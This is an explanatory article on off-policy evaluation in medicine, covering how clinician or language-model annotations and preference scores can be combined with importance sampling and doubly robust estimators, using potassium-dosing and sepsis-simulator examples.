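Filling the gaps with an annotation model's predictions, known as *imputation*, avoids this problem. When there are few distinct states, the model is the average annotation for each state and action. In the example, every patient without an annotation would get 0.85, and the estimate would be 0.85 regardless of how many patients the clinicians had annotated. If the average comes from a few poor answers, imputation spreads their errors to every similar patient. Tang and Wiens fitted their model to numerical answers, but one could also try fitting it to preferences, as the next section explains.

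A hospital can also choose which annotations to collect. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget among sources such as experts and language models, which differ in cost and accuracy. Their method uses a doubly robust estimator, and an annotation tends to be more useful where the new policy often takes an action that the records rarely contain. Compared with using no annotations, their allocation reduced the mean squared error by 21 per cent in a simulated clinical problem and by 11 per cent in an education problem with annotations from language models. These gains are useful but much smaller than those in Tang and Wiens's main experiment.

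### The sepsis simulator

That experiment used a simulator of patients with sepsis. It describes each patient with five variables (diabetes status, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), which together make 1,440 possible states. At each step the policy gives or withholds a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient is discharged, −1 if the patient dies and 0 if neither has happened after 20 steps.

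Tang and Wiens generated 50 datasets of 1,000 episodes each. The behaviour policy chose a random action 10 per cent of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. They evaluated the best policy and 25 others that took the wrong action in 50 to 400 of the states, and compared the estimates with each policy's true value from the simulator. In the table, the error is the root mean squared error of the estimated values, and the rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order. The last column shows how often the method correctly judged whether a policy was better or worse than the behaviour policy.

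| Method | Error | Rank correlation | Better or worse than current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDIS without annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 | 76.5% |
| Ideal annotations added as new trajectories | 0.128 | 0.089 | 50.0% |
| C-PDIS, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| C-PDIS, annotations assume current practice | 0.070 | 0.961 | 86.8% |
| C-PDIS, the same annotations after correction | 0.028 | 0.979 | 90.1% |

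Adding perfect annotations as new trajectories was worse than ignoring them. With the same annotations, C-PDIS reduced the error by almost 90 per cent and raised the effective sample size from 77 to 994 episodes. Estimates based on annotations that assumed current practice still ranked the policies well, but they wrongly rated 22 per cent of the worse policies as at least as good as current practice. The correction reduced this to 4 per cent. A hospital deciding whether to try a new treatment may care more about avoiding these mistakes than about the average error.

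The baseline without annotations makes C-PDIS look somewhat better than it should, because its error of 0.113 pools ordinary and weighted importance sampling. Ordinary importance sampling alone had an error of 0.079 and a rank correlation of 0.868. Compared with that, uncorrected annotations reduced the error only slightly, to 0.070, but they still improved the ranking.

Random noise did little harm when every untried action had an annotation, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. In slides on the same experiments, Tang and Wiens report an error of 0.029 and a rank correlation of 0.977 with noisy annotations, compared with an error of 0.067 and a rank correlation of 0.823 with missing ones. Noisy and missing annotations together were worse, and with only a tenth of the annotations and enough noise, C-PDIS did worse than PDIS without any annotations.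 Imputing the missing annotations helped at every level of missing data they show, though less when the annotations were noisy.

All the annotations were simulated. The ideal ones came from the exact action values of each policy, and the others from the action values of the behaviour policy. Complete coverage would take up to 20,000 annotations per dataset, and the ideal case would require a separate set for each of the 26 policies. Tang and Wiens chose to develop the theory before asking clinicians for that many annotations, so the experiment shows how to use good annotations but not whether clinicians can provide them.

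## How could a preference model supply the annotations?

Tang and Wiens suggest learning an annotation model from preferences, but they leave open how to turn preferences into annotations that meet their conditions. Preference scores don't have the same zero or unit as the rewards. The scores from the clinicians' comparisons were 0 for 0 mEq of potassium, 0.405 for 10 mEq and 1.792 for 20 mEq, and the last is higher than any reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The logged rewards can determine the zero, but the unit is harder to find.

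### From scores to rewards

Let $f(s,a)$ be the preference model's score for dose $a$ and patient $s$, and suppose that

$$f(s,a)=\beta\,\bar R(s,a)+c(s),$$

where $\bar R(s,a)$ is the true expected reward, $\beta$ is the judges' consistency and $c(s)$ is the unknown constant for that patient. This is a strong assumption, because it requires judges to compare doses by the same reward that the hospital logs. The rest of this derivation follows from the definitions and is not an experimental result.

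The difference in value between two policies is

$$V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\big)\,f(s,a)\Big].$$

The constant $c(s)$ cancels, as an earlier section explained. A policy that gives 0 or 20 mEq with equal probability has an average score of 0.896, while one that always gives 10 mEq has a score of 0.405. If $\beta$ is 4, the first policy's average reward per patient is (0.896 − 0.405) / 4 = 0.123 higher.

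A hospital already knows the value of one policy, since the average logged reward estimates the value of current practice. It can use the same idea for each patient. If a patient received dose $a$ and earned reward $r$, the *anchored annotation* for an untried dose $\tilde a$ is

$$g^{\tilde a}=r+\frac{f(s,\tilde a)-f(s,a)}{\beta}.$$

If the logged reward is right on average for that patient and dose, so is the annotation:

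$$\mathbb E\big[g^{\tilde a}\mid s,a\big]=\bar R(s,a)+\frac{\beta\bar R(s,\tilde a)-\beta\bar R(s,a)}{\beta}=\bar R(s,\tilde a).$$

Suppose a patient received 10 mEq and the reward was 0.5. With $\beta=4$, the annotation for 20 mEq is 0.5 + (1.792 − 0.405) / 4 = 0.847. With $\beta=2$, the same clinicians' answers give an annotation of 1.193, which is impossible for a reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

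An impossible annotation for one patient doesn't prove that $\beta$ is wrong, because the patient may have done unusually well. Suppose half of such patients get a reward of 0.2 on 10 mEq and the other half 0.8. With $\beta=4$, their annotations for 20 mEq are 0.547 and 1.147, which average to the correct 0.847. Reducing the second to 1 would lower the average to 0.77. But $\beta$ must be large enough to keep the expected reward for 20 mEq from exceeding 1. If patients like these average 0.5 on 10 mEq, $\beta$ must be at least 1.386 / 0.5 = 2.77. The scale sets no upper limit on $\beta$, because a larger $\beta$ only brings the doses' expected rewards closer together.

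### What anchoring does to the estimate

Putting anchored annotations into C-IS with equal weights gives each record the value

$$\hat v=r+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)\,f(s,\tilde a)-f(s,a)\Big].$$

This is the patient's logged reward plus the estimated gain from switching to the new rule. If the new rule gives 20 mEq with probability 0.7 and 10 mEq otherwise, the patient above contributes 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.347 = 0.743.

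If the hospital uses a wrong value $\hat\beta$, it multiplies every estimated gain by $\beta/\hat\beta$. In the terms that Mandyam and colleagues use, the annotations are biased by

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}-1\Big)\big(\bar R(s,\tilde a)-\bar R(s,a)\big).$$

Using $\beta = 2$ when the true value is 4 doubles the estimated gain but doesn't change its sign. If $\beta$ is the same for all patients, a hospital needs to know it only to decide whether an improvement is large enough to justify a trial.

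Anchoring also changes the variance. The guarantee that Tang and Wiens prove for equal weights no longer applies, because their proof adds up the variances of the logged reward and the annotations with no covariance between them. Anchored annotations all contain the same logged reward, so their noise doesn't average out within a record. If the scores and $\beta$ are exact, the variance per record becomes

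$$\mathbb V_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb E_s\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\sigma^2(s,a).$$

For the potassium rule in the previous section, importance sampling had a variance of 0.310 and C-IS with independent annotations had 0.0058. Anchored annotations give 0.01, which is still about 31 times lower than importance sampling. If every dose has equally noisy rewards, anchoring can't have a higher variance than importance sampling.

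Anchoring can do worse than importance sampling when the noise differs between doses. Suppose clinicians gave two doses equally often, and the new rule always gives the first. The reward for the first dose is always 0.1, while rewards for the second have a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance per record is then 0.01 for importance sampling and 0.045 for anchoring, because anchoring uses noisy rewards from a dose the new rule never gives. These variances don't include errors in the scores and in $\beta$, which don't average out over more patients.

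Anchoring adds this noise, but it also offers some protection against hidden differences between patients. Suppose some patients have an illness that isn't in the chart and lowers their reward by 0.2 on every dose, and clinicians tend to give these patients 20 mEq. Their logged rewards are 0.2 lower, so their anchored annotations are correctly 0.2 lower too. An annotator who sees only the chart would miss the illness and describe a typical patient. A hospital could reduce the noise by anchoring to the average reward of similar patients on the same dose, but it would lose this protection. Neither kind of anchoring helps if the hidden illness changes the difference in reward between doses.

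### Finding the unit in the records

A hospital can use its records to estimate $\beta$ if similar patients received different doses. Suppose that, among patients with similar charts, the average reward was 0.50 with 10 mEq and 0.85 with 20 mEq. If the scores for the two doses differ by 1.386, the estimate of $\beta$ is 1.386 / 0.35 = 3.96. With many kinds of patients, the hospital could regress the recorded reward on the score, with a separate intercept for each kind. The slope estimates $1/\beta$, which the annotation formula uses.

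The estimate can be very imprecise. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are 20 patients on each dose, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in reward runs from about 0.16 to 0.54. The corresponding values of $\beta$ run from 8.5 down to 2.6. Pooling many kinds of patients narrows this range, but only if $\beta$ is the same for all of them.

We can't determine $\beta$ from the records if every patient of a given kind received the same dose, because the dose's score then doesn't vary within a group. The same is true if clinicians gave similar patients different doses that were equally good. Comparing different kinds of patients doesn't help, because each kind has its own unknown constant.

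Confounding can also bias the estimate of $\beta$. If clinicians gave 20 mEq mainly to sicker patients, the average reward on 20 mEq might be 0.60 instead of 0.85. The estimate of $\beta$ would then be 13.9, and the annotations would greatly understate the benefit of 20 mEq. The protection described above applies to each patient's logged reward but not to a $\beta$ estimated by comparing patients.

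Importance sampling already works where clinicians varied the dose, so preferences are largely unnecessary there. They would be most useful for extending the evidence to doses that nobody received. For example, one could estimate $\beta$ from 10 and 20 mEq and then apply it to comparisons with 40 mEq, which no patient was given. This assumes that clinicians are as consistent about 40 mEq as about the doses they know, which is doubtful because they never use it.

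### Finding the unit from ratings

The hospital can instead ask clinicians to estimate a few rewards. Suppose they say that a certain patient would earn 0.50 with 10 mEq and 0.85 with 20 mEq. The same calculation again gives a $\beta$ of 3.96, but doesn't require any variation in the records. The ratings must be in the same units as the reward, though. A clinician who avoids the ends of the scale might say 0.55 and 0.70, which would give a $\beta$ of 9.2. Asking for the expected blood level and calculating the reward from it may be safer, although this ignores the effect of uncertainty about the level.

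Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to give but don't supply the unit. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines these ratings with comparisons and treats each rating as a comparison between an option and an unknown threshold. It shows that multiplying all the options' values and the threshold by any positive number, and dividing the judges' accuracy by the same number, doesn't change the probability of any answer. The ratings do provide information about the average level of the options, which comparisons can't.

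Goldberger and Rudi fix the scale by choosing how widely the true values vary. They then calculate the judges' accuracy from the probability $P$ that a comparison of two random options picks the better one. Their formula can be rearranged as

$$\beta=\frac{\tan\big(\pi(P-\tfrac12)\big)}{\sqrt2\,\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. If clinicians pick the better dose 80 per cent of the time and expected rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\beta$ is 4.9. Their model uses the normal curve, and the equivalent for the logistic curve is roughly 8. A hospital would need test cases with known answers to measure $P$, and it would need to know the spread of true rewards.

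Another option is to ask clinicians whether one dose is better than another by at least a stated margin. Eight clinicians in ten prefer 20 mEq to 10, so the log-odds are 1.386. If only 64 per cent say that 20 mEq would be better by at least 0.2, the log-odds fall by 0.811 to 0.575, so $\beta$ is 0.811 / 0.2, or about 4. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related condition for language models, with a known margin in each comparison. The margins determine the scale if the reward differences sum to zero around a loop of comparisons and the margins do not. This method is difficult to use in a hospital because clinicians have to know what a reward difference of 0.2 means.

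Researchers have fitted ratings and comparisons together in other fields. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) sets the score of every undistorted reference image to zero and estimates the parameters that link ratings to comparison scores. The reference images provide a common zero, much as the logged dose does for each patient. The unit is based on how many observers can see a difference, but no similar convention would define the unit of a potassium reward.

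*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) also treats ratings as comparisons with a threshold, which its model learns from the data. It found that, for a fixed budget, combining ratings and comparisons can be more accurate than using either alone. This happened when the order of the best options mattered most and the program concentrated its comparisons on those options. Ratings quickly give a rough estimate for many options, and comparisons help separate the close ones. A hospital might likewise collect mostly comparisons and add a few numerical ratings to set the unit. It should spread the ratings over patients and doses to check whether one value of $\beta$ fits them all.

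### Response times

People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, and *ResponseRank* uses response time as a signal of preference strength. The main theory behind this link is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a judge accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, and then chooses. The average rate of accumulation, called the drift, depends on how different the options are. A cautious judge sets the boundaries further apart, which makes answers slower and more accurate.

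*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version in which the drift equals the difference in reward. Without the times, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With the times, one can separate caution from drift. If a judge prefers the better option with probability $p$ and takes $T$ seconds on average, the size of the drift is

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2T}}.$$

In an earlier section's example, careful clinicians preferred 20 mEq to 40 in 80 per cent of cases and hurried ones did so in 60 per cent. If the careful clinicians take 41.6 seconds on average and the hurried ones 4.05, the drift is 0.1 for both groups. Both see the same difference between the doses, and the hurried clinicians simply stop deliberating sooner.

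This puts the judges on a common scale, but not on the scale of the logged reward. Fixing the amount of noise in the evidence lets us set the drift equal to the reward difference, which is a choice of unit. The hospital still has to use ratings or records to learn how much logged reward a drift of 0.1 represents.

Response times might also help when judges disagree because they have different preferences. Choices alone can't always reveal the average of their utilities, as an earlier section explained. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that each judge follows the drift-diffusion model with a personal drift, and it uses response times to estimate the average drift. Collecting the times needn't take much extra work, since even experiments designed for other purposes often have time stamps, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using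 Response Time Data* (2025) notes. In a hospital, though, judges would spend much of the time reading the chart, so a slow response could mean either a close decision or a long chart.

### Action preferences over several steps

If clinicians consider outcomes beyond the next blood test, the score becomes $\beta Q^\pi(s,a)+c(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy they expect for later doses.

In the previous section's example, starting the patient with 40 mEq would bring a total of 1.2 under current practice and 1.6 under the new rule. Suppose starting with 20 mEq brings a total of 1 in both cases, and $\beta$ is 4. Clinicians will prefer 40 mEq 69 per cent of the time if they expect current practice and 92 per cent of the time if they expect the new rule. If nobody tells them which to assume, the comparisons may mix the two assumptions.

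The anchor has to match the assumption:

| The judge expects later doses to follow | Suitable anchor | What the annotation estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The logged return from this step onwards | The action value under current practice |
| The new rule | The logged reward plus the discounted C-PDIS estimate from the next step | The action value under the new rule |
| The best possible treatment | Neither, unless one of these policies is the best one | In general, no policy's action value |

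The second row gives what C-PDIS requires. At each step, the estimate becomes

$$\hat v_t=r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}+\frac1\beta\Big[\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)f_t(s_t,\tilde a)-f_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The calculation works backwards from the last step. If $\hat v_{t+1}$ is right on average for the next state, then $r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}$ is right on average for the logged action, and the score differences extend this to the other actions. However, the judges must know the new rule well enough to predict its later doses, so the hospital can't hide the rule from them.

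The first row is easier for clinicians, but its annotations need Tang and Wiens's correction, which isn't available for doses missing from the records. An anchored return also includes random variation from every later step, so the annotations become noisier as treatment gets longer.

### Trajectory preferences and the missing dynamics

Comparing whole courses of treatment avoids the question about later doses. But the reward fitted to such comparisons doesn't predict the blood level after an untried dose, so the hospital would also need a transition model.

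Ren and Xie learn future values from the logged transitions, but values learned this way can't replace annotations for a dose that nobody received. They also treat the scale of the Bradley–Terry model as fixed and limit each step's reward to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for learning a good policy, but it doesn't address how to estimate $\beta$.

For potassium, preferences between recorded courses would add very little, because the hospital already has a reward formula and only needs to learn the effects of untried doses. A clinician could compare a recorded course with an imagined one, but would first have to predict the imagined course, which is the same prediction that an action preference requires.

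### Are the judges predicting the logged reward?

A clinician may have good reasons to prefer the dose with the lower logged reward. Suppose 40 mEq would bring nine patients in ten to 4.0 mEq per litre and the tenth to 7.0, while 20 mEq would leave everyone at 2.7. Under the smooth reward formula, the average reward is 0.961 for 40 mEq and 0.950 for 20 mEq. Many clinicians might prefer 20 mEq because a level of 7.0 is dangerous to the heart. An anchored annotation would then rank the doses in the opposite order from the logged reward, and no positive value of $\beta$ could make the two rankings agree.

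*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements. In *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own standards to new cases. In *evidence*, they help to establish a fact, such as whether a language model's answer about a medication dose is correct, or to establish what a community believes. In *authority*, they have standing to decide what the system should do, for example as representatives of the public.

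Counterfactual annotations need factual evidence about the reward that another dose would have brought, so a hospital should collect comparisons from clinicians who know how potassium responds to treatment. It should ask them which dose would bring the level closer to the normal range. If asked "Which dose do you prefer?", they may also consider pain, convenience and acceptable risk. Coyne warns that when instructions are vague, some annotators follow the designers, others report their own beliefs and others decide what ought to happen. No single $\beta$ would then connect the scores to the reward.

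The hospital should also be careful about removing clinicians who disagree with it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Coyne classes as extension, screened out some applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. That makes sense if annotators are meant to reproduce the researchers' judgements. If the hospital did the same, its annotations could repeat what the designers of the new rule already believed.

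Coyne considers a single verdict, such as a majority vote, usually sufficient for questions of fact, but anchoring requires the share of clinicians who chose each dose, because the size of the score gap comes from that share. Even if every clinician is trying to predict the logged reward, the share may measure how sure they are and not how much the doses differ in reward. Clinicians might agree almost unanimously that 20 mEq is slightly better than 10, yet be evenly divided over whether 20 or 40 is better, even though the difference between those two is much larger.

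The records allow a partial check. If the difference between 0 and 10 mEq implies a $\beta$ of 4 and the difference between 10 and 20 mEq implies 12, no single conversion fits both. The cause could be a different criterion, differences in certainty or confounding in the records. With only two doses, the hospital would have just one estimate of $\beta$ and couldn't detect the problem this way.

If clinicians have the authority to decide what counts as good treatment, their disagreement with the reward formula is a reason to change it. The hospital could then use their preferences between outcomes to write a new formula, and recalculate the logged rewards from the old blood tests. It would still have to estimate separately what the untried doses would have done.

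## What happens when the annotations are wrong?

A clinician who rarely gives 40 mEq of potassium may misjudge what it does. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam and colleagues describe such errors with two quantities for each state and action. *Annotation bias*, $\varepsilon$, is how far the annotations are off on average. *Excess noise*, $\Delta$, is how much more they vary than real rewards do:

$$\mathbb E[g]=\bar R(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a),\qquad \mathbb V[g]=\sigma^2(s,a)+\Delta(s,a).$$

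If patients on 40 mEq have an average reward of 0.85 with a variance of 0.01, and clinicians' annotations average 0.65 with a variance of 0.05, the annotations have a bias of −0.2 and excess noise of 0.04.

C-IS, the importance-sampling estimator with annotations, passes most of this bias on. With complete annotations and equal weights, its own bias is

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\,\varepsilon(s,a)\Big].$$

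The factor $1-\pi_b$ is the share of patients for whom the value of that dose comes from an annotation rather than a real reward. In the running example, clinicians gave 20 mEq nine times in ten and 40 mEq once in ten, while the new rule gives 40 mEq with probability 0.3. The estimate is then off by 0.3 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.054, so even with more patients it settles at 0.866 instead of the true value, 0.92. Noise in the annotations causes no bias, and it averages out if the annotators' errors are independent.

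### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's prediction and uses the real rewards to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\underbrace{\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s_i)\,\hat R(s_i,a)}_{\text{direct method}}+\underbrace{\rho_i\,\big(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)}_{\text{correction}}\Big].$$

Here $\hat R$ is a reward model in the statisticians' sense and $\rho_i$ is the importance-sampling ratio. The regression in an earlier section was right about 20 mEq but predicted 1.15 instead of 0.85 for 40 mEq, so the direct method gave 1.01. Ten patients in a hundred received 40 mEq. Each has a ratio of 3 and a reward 0.3 below the prediction, so each contributes −0.9. Together they lower the estimate by 0.09, to the correct value of 0.92.

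*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proved that the estimate is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good. If the reward model is right, the differences in the correction average zero, so wrong ratios don't change the estimate on average. If the ratios are right, the correction removes the reward model's error. If both are wrong, some error remains. Suppose the hospital believes its clinicians gave 40 mEq two times in ten, when they actually gave it once in ten. The ratio falls to 1.5, the correction shrinks to −0.045 and the estimate is 0.965.

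The estimator also varies less than importance sampling, because the ratio multiplies only the part of the reward that the model failed to predict. In this example, the variance per record is 0.310 for importance sampling, 0.087 for the doubly robust estimator with the bad regression, and 0.014 for the doubly robust estimator with a perfect one. The unbiasedness result assumes that the hospital fits the regression to different records from those it uses for the estimate.

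### Three places to put the annotations

Adding the annotations to the records as extra patients biases the estimate here for the same reason as in importance sampling. In a small test with perfect annotations, Mandyam and colleagues found a bias of 0.30 with this approach and almost none with the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

They therefore studied three other estimators. A plus sign marks the part that uses annotations:

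- **DM+-IS** fits the reward model to real rewards and annotations together, and corrects it with real rewards only.
- **DM-IS+** fits the reward model to real rewards only, and uses annotations in the correction, weighted as in C-IS.
- **DM+-IS+** uses annotations in both parts.

Only DM+-IS stays unbiased when the annotations are biased. Let $\hat R^+$ be the reward model that has learned from the annotations, and $e(a)=\hat R^+(s,a)-\bar R(s,a)$ its error for dose $a$. For a given kind of patient, the direct-method part is off by $\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,e(a)$. The correction averages

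$$\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\big(\bar R(s,a)-\hat R^+(s,a)\big)=-\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,e(a),$$

so the two errors cancel, whatever the annotators got wrong. In DM-IS+ and DM+-IS+, the correction compares the prediction partly with annotations, which can't reveal their own bias. Both have exactly the same bias as C-IS. With complete annotations and equal weights they are in fact identical to C-IS, because the reward model drops out.

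The table shows the value each estimate converges to if annotators assign 0.65 to 40 mEq. It assumes that the annotations are complete and equally weighted. The last column also assumes that the reward model's only information about 40 mEq comes from the annotations.

| Estimator | Clinicians gave 40 mEq once in ten | Clinicians never gave 40 mEq |
|---|---|---|
| DM+-IS | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| DM-IS+ | 0.866 | 0.86 |
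| DM+-IS+ | 0.866 | 0.86 |
| True value | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Bad annotations make the reward model worse, which increases the variance of DM+-IS even though the estimator is unbiased. The error of 0.2 on 40 mEq adds as much as 0.032 to the variance per record, compared with the 0.014 that remains with a perfect model. DM+-IS also needs correct ratios. When Mandyam and colleagues deliberately used a wrong behaviour policy in a small simulation, the bias of DM+-IS grew with the size of the mistake.

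### Actions that nobody took

The guarantee for DM+-IS requires real data on every action the evaluation policy takes. The cancellation above divides by $\pi_b(a\mid s)$, and if that is zero, no patient's reward corrects the prediction for that dose. The estimate then includes the whole annotation error, as the last column of the table shows. In the extreme case Xiang and colleagues describe, the clinicians always took one action and the new policy always takes another, so DM+-IS returns the reward model's prediction for the new action.

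This restriction is serious because annotations were originally collected to cover untried doses. Where the guarantee holds, the ordinary doubly robust estimator is also unbiased, so the only thing annotations can improve is its precision. For doses that don't appear in the records, the estimate must rely on the annotations or on extrapolation.

A hospital can at least work out how much depends on the missing dose. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) calculates upper and lower bounds on the uncovered part's contribution, assuming that the expected reward doesn't change too abruptly. Suppose the expected reward for potassium changes by at most 0.01 per mEq. If the expected reward is 0.95 for 20 mEq, then for 40 mEq it is at least 0.75 and at most 1, the top of the scale. The new rule's expected reward is then between 0.89 and 0.965. An annotation of 0.65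 for 40 mEq would be below the lower bound of 0.75, so either the annotators or the assumption must be wrong.

Relying on annotations can still be much better than extrapolating without them. In *APRIL*, Mandyam and colleagues used a direct method with annotations from language models and no correction. Where the doses in the records differed most from those of the new policy, annotations cut the error by up to 83 per cent for potassium and 49 per cent for sodium.

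### Testing the three estimators

The *CANDOR* experiments used two simulators and one set of hospital records. Heartsteps simulates a phone app that either sends its user a prompt to walk or does nothing, and the reward depends on the number of steps. Each dataset had 200 records and an annotation for every untried action. The sepsis simulator had 1,442 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation. The sepsis data had 700 records with one annotation each, covering only a small part of the untried actions. In both simulators, the researchers knew the true rewards and could choose how much bias and noise to add to the annotations.

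Annotation bias increased error far more than noise did. In Heartsteps, the error of C-IS, DM-IS+ and DM+-IS+ grew in proportion to the bias, while extra noise hardly changed it. The error of DM+-IS stayed nearly constant throughout.

The researchers then made the reward model wrong too. In Heartsteps, for example, they removed the variable that represents the effect of a prompt. DM+-IS matched or beat the best of the other methods at every level of annotation bias. In the sepsis simulator, they compared it with the best method for each setting, which had a correct reward model and used annotations only if they were perfect. DM+-IS had neither advantage but stayed fairly close to that method. The guarantee didn't apply to at least three of the six behaviour policies in the sepsis test, because they never gave some treatments that the new policy used. That makes the result encouraging, but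 the published averages cover all six policies, so we can't tell how DM+-IS did on those policies alone.

When the reward model had the right form, the direct method and the ordinary doubly robust estimator did best, and neither uses annotations. So a hospital whose reward model is already good may gain nothing from buying annotations.

The third test used 652 of the Boston hospital's potassium records, from the public database MIMIC-IV. It used the all-or-nothing reward, with a normal range of 3.5 to 5 mEq per litre. The "old policy" was how clinicians dosed patients without kidney disease, and the "new policy" was how they dosed patients with the disease, who generally get lower doses. The kidney patients' average reward served as the true value. OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the annotations. It first summarised a patient's chart and then, as in *APRIL*, predicted the potassium level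 after a different dose.

With 100 annotations, DM+-IS had the lowest error, and its 95 per cent interval didn't overlap with any other method's. C-IS had the highest error, which suggests that o1's annotations were biased. Adding annotations reduced the error of DM+-IS at first, then made little difference. The errors of DM-IS+ and DM+-IS+ stayed high however many annotations were used.

This is the most realistic of the three tests, but the true value it measures estimates against is questionable. The estimates use the charts of patients with healthy kidneys, while the true value comes from patients with kidney disease, whose bodies handle the same dose differently. Some of each method's error therefore comes from comparing different people, and a method could look good because its error happened to offset this difference. The test also used only one pair of policies.

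### How many annotations are worth buying?

Xiang and colleagues take DM+-IS as given and ask which annotations to buy. They assume that every action the new policy takes has some chance of occurring in the records, so the question is only about variance. For one kind of patient and one dose, the reward model's prediction is the plain average of $n_f$ real rewards and $n$ annotations. Ignoring the patient's other doses, the resulting error is proportional to

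$$\Big(\frac{n\,\varepsilon}{n_f+n}\Big)^2+(1-\pi_b)\,\frac{n_f\sigma^2+n(\sigma^2+\Delta)}{(n_f+n)^2}.$$

The first term is the squared bias that the annotations bring in, and the second is the random error that they help to average out. Comparing $n=1$ with $n=0$ gives the *first-annotation threshold*. One annotation does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2\le(1-\pi_b)\Big(\frac{n_f+1}{n_f}\,\sigma^2-\Delta\Big).$$

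Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 with variance 0.25, and the excess variance of the annotations is 0.1. For a dose with a behaviour probability of 0.2 and four real observations, the right-hand side is 0.8 × (1.25 × 0.25 − 0.1) = 0.17, so a bias of up to 0.41 is tolerable. For a dose with a probability of 0.8 and forty observations, it is 0.2 × (1.025 × 0.25 − 0.1) = 0.031, so the limit on the bias is 0.18.

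The limit of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 is high because it applies to a single annotation, which four real rewards still outweigh. As the number of annotations grows, the bias comes to dominate. The table also gives the limit for an unlimited number of annotations, which is $\varepsilon^2<(1-\pi_b)\,\sigma^2/n_f$. It shows that the factor $1-\pi_b$ disappears from the first limit when the calculation includes the patient's other doses and the reward model has no bias so far.

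| Largest tolerable bias | Probability 0.2, four observations | Probability 0.8, forty observations |
|---|---|---|
| One annotation, this dose alone | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| One annotation, other doses included | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited annotations, this dose alone | 0.22 | 0.04 |

As the number of annotations grows from one to infinity, the error can behave in four ways, which Xiang and colleagues call regimes. Noise counts as high if the excess variance is larger than the variance of real rewards, and bias counts as high if $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $(1-\pi_b)(\sigma^2+\Delta)/(2n_f)$.

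| Bias | Noise | Error as annotations increase | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Rises | None |
| High | Low | Falls, then rises | A limited number |
| Low | Low | Falls | As many as possible |
| Low | High | Rises, then falls | A large batch or none |

For the dose with four observations, bias counts as high above 0.19. With a bias of 0.3, the first annotation reduces the error, the third brings it back to its level with no annotations, and a fourth raises it above that level.

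A large batch of noisy annotations is worth buying only if the bias is also below the limit for unlimited annotations. The initial rise happens because a noisy annotation counts as much as a real reward. Mandyam and colleagues recommend giving less weight to annotations known to be imperfect, which should avoid much of this problem.

To divide a budget among several annotators, Xiang and colleagues start from one allocation and repeatedly look for a better one, taking into account how the errors on a patient's different doses interact. In the simulated clinic mentioned earlier, which had 100 kinds of patients, five treatments, 1,000 records and four annotators, the allocation reduced the mean squared error by 20.58 per cent compared with buying no annotations. In the education test, three language models predicted how long students using an online mathematics tutor would take to answer. Their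 6,000 annotations cost 50 cents and reduced the mean squared error by 10.77 per cent. The typical size of the error fell by about 11 per cent in the clinic and 5.5 per cent in the education test.

The elaborate search contributed little of this. Buying the annotation that helped most at each step achieved 20.4 per cent in the clinic, and buying the one that helped most per dollar achieved 10.6 per cent in the tutoring data.

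These figures depend on the buyer knowing each annotator's bias and noise. When the researchers estimated the bias and noise from pilot data, the reductions were 19.13 and 8.47 per cent. But the pilot used 20 real rewards for every combination of patient and treatment, or 10,000 in the clinic, to decide how to supplement 1,000 records. A hospital with that many extra rewards would do better to use them directly in the reward model. A hospital without them would have to estimate the bias from far less data, and would have no real rewards to compare the annotations with for a dose that nobody received.

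### Errors that a preference model repeats

Xiang and colleagues assume that annotations are independent draws, so ten annotations contain ten separate errors. A preference model's predictions aren't independent. If you run the model ten times on the same patient and dose, you get the same number each time. If it has learned from its judges to underrate 40 mEq, it underrates that dose for every similar patient. The hospital should therefore count the model's error as bias, even if it began as random disagreement among a few clinicians, and shouldn't expect more predictions to reduce it.

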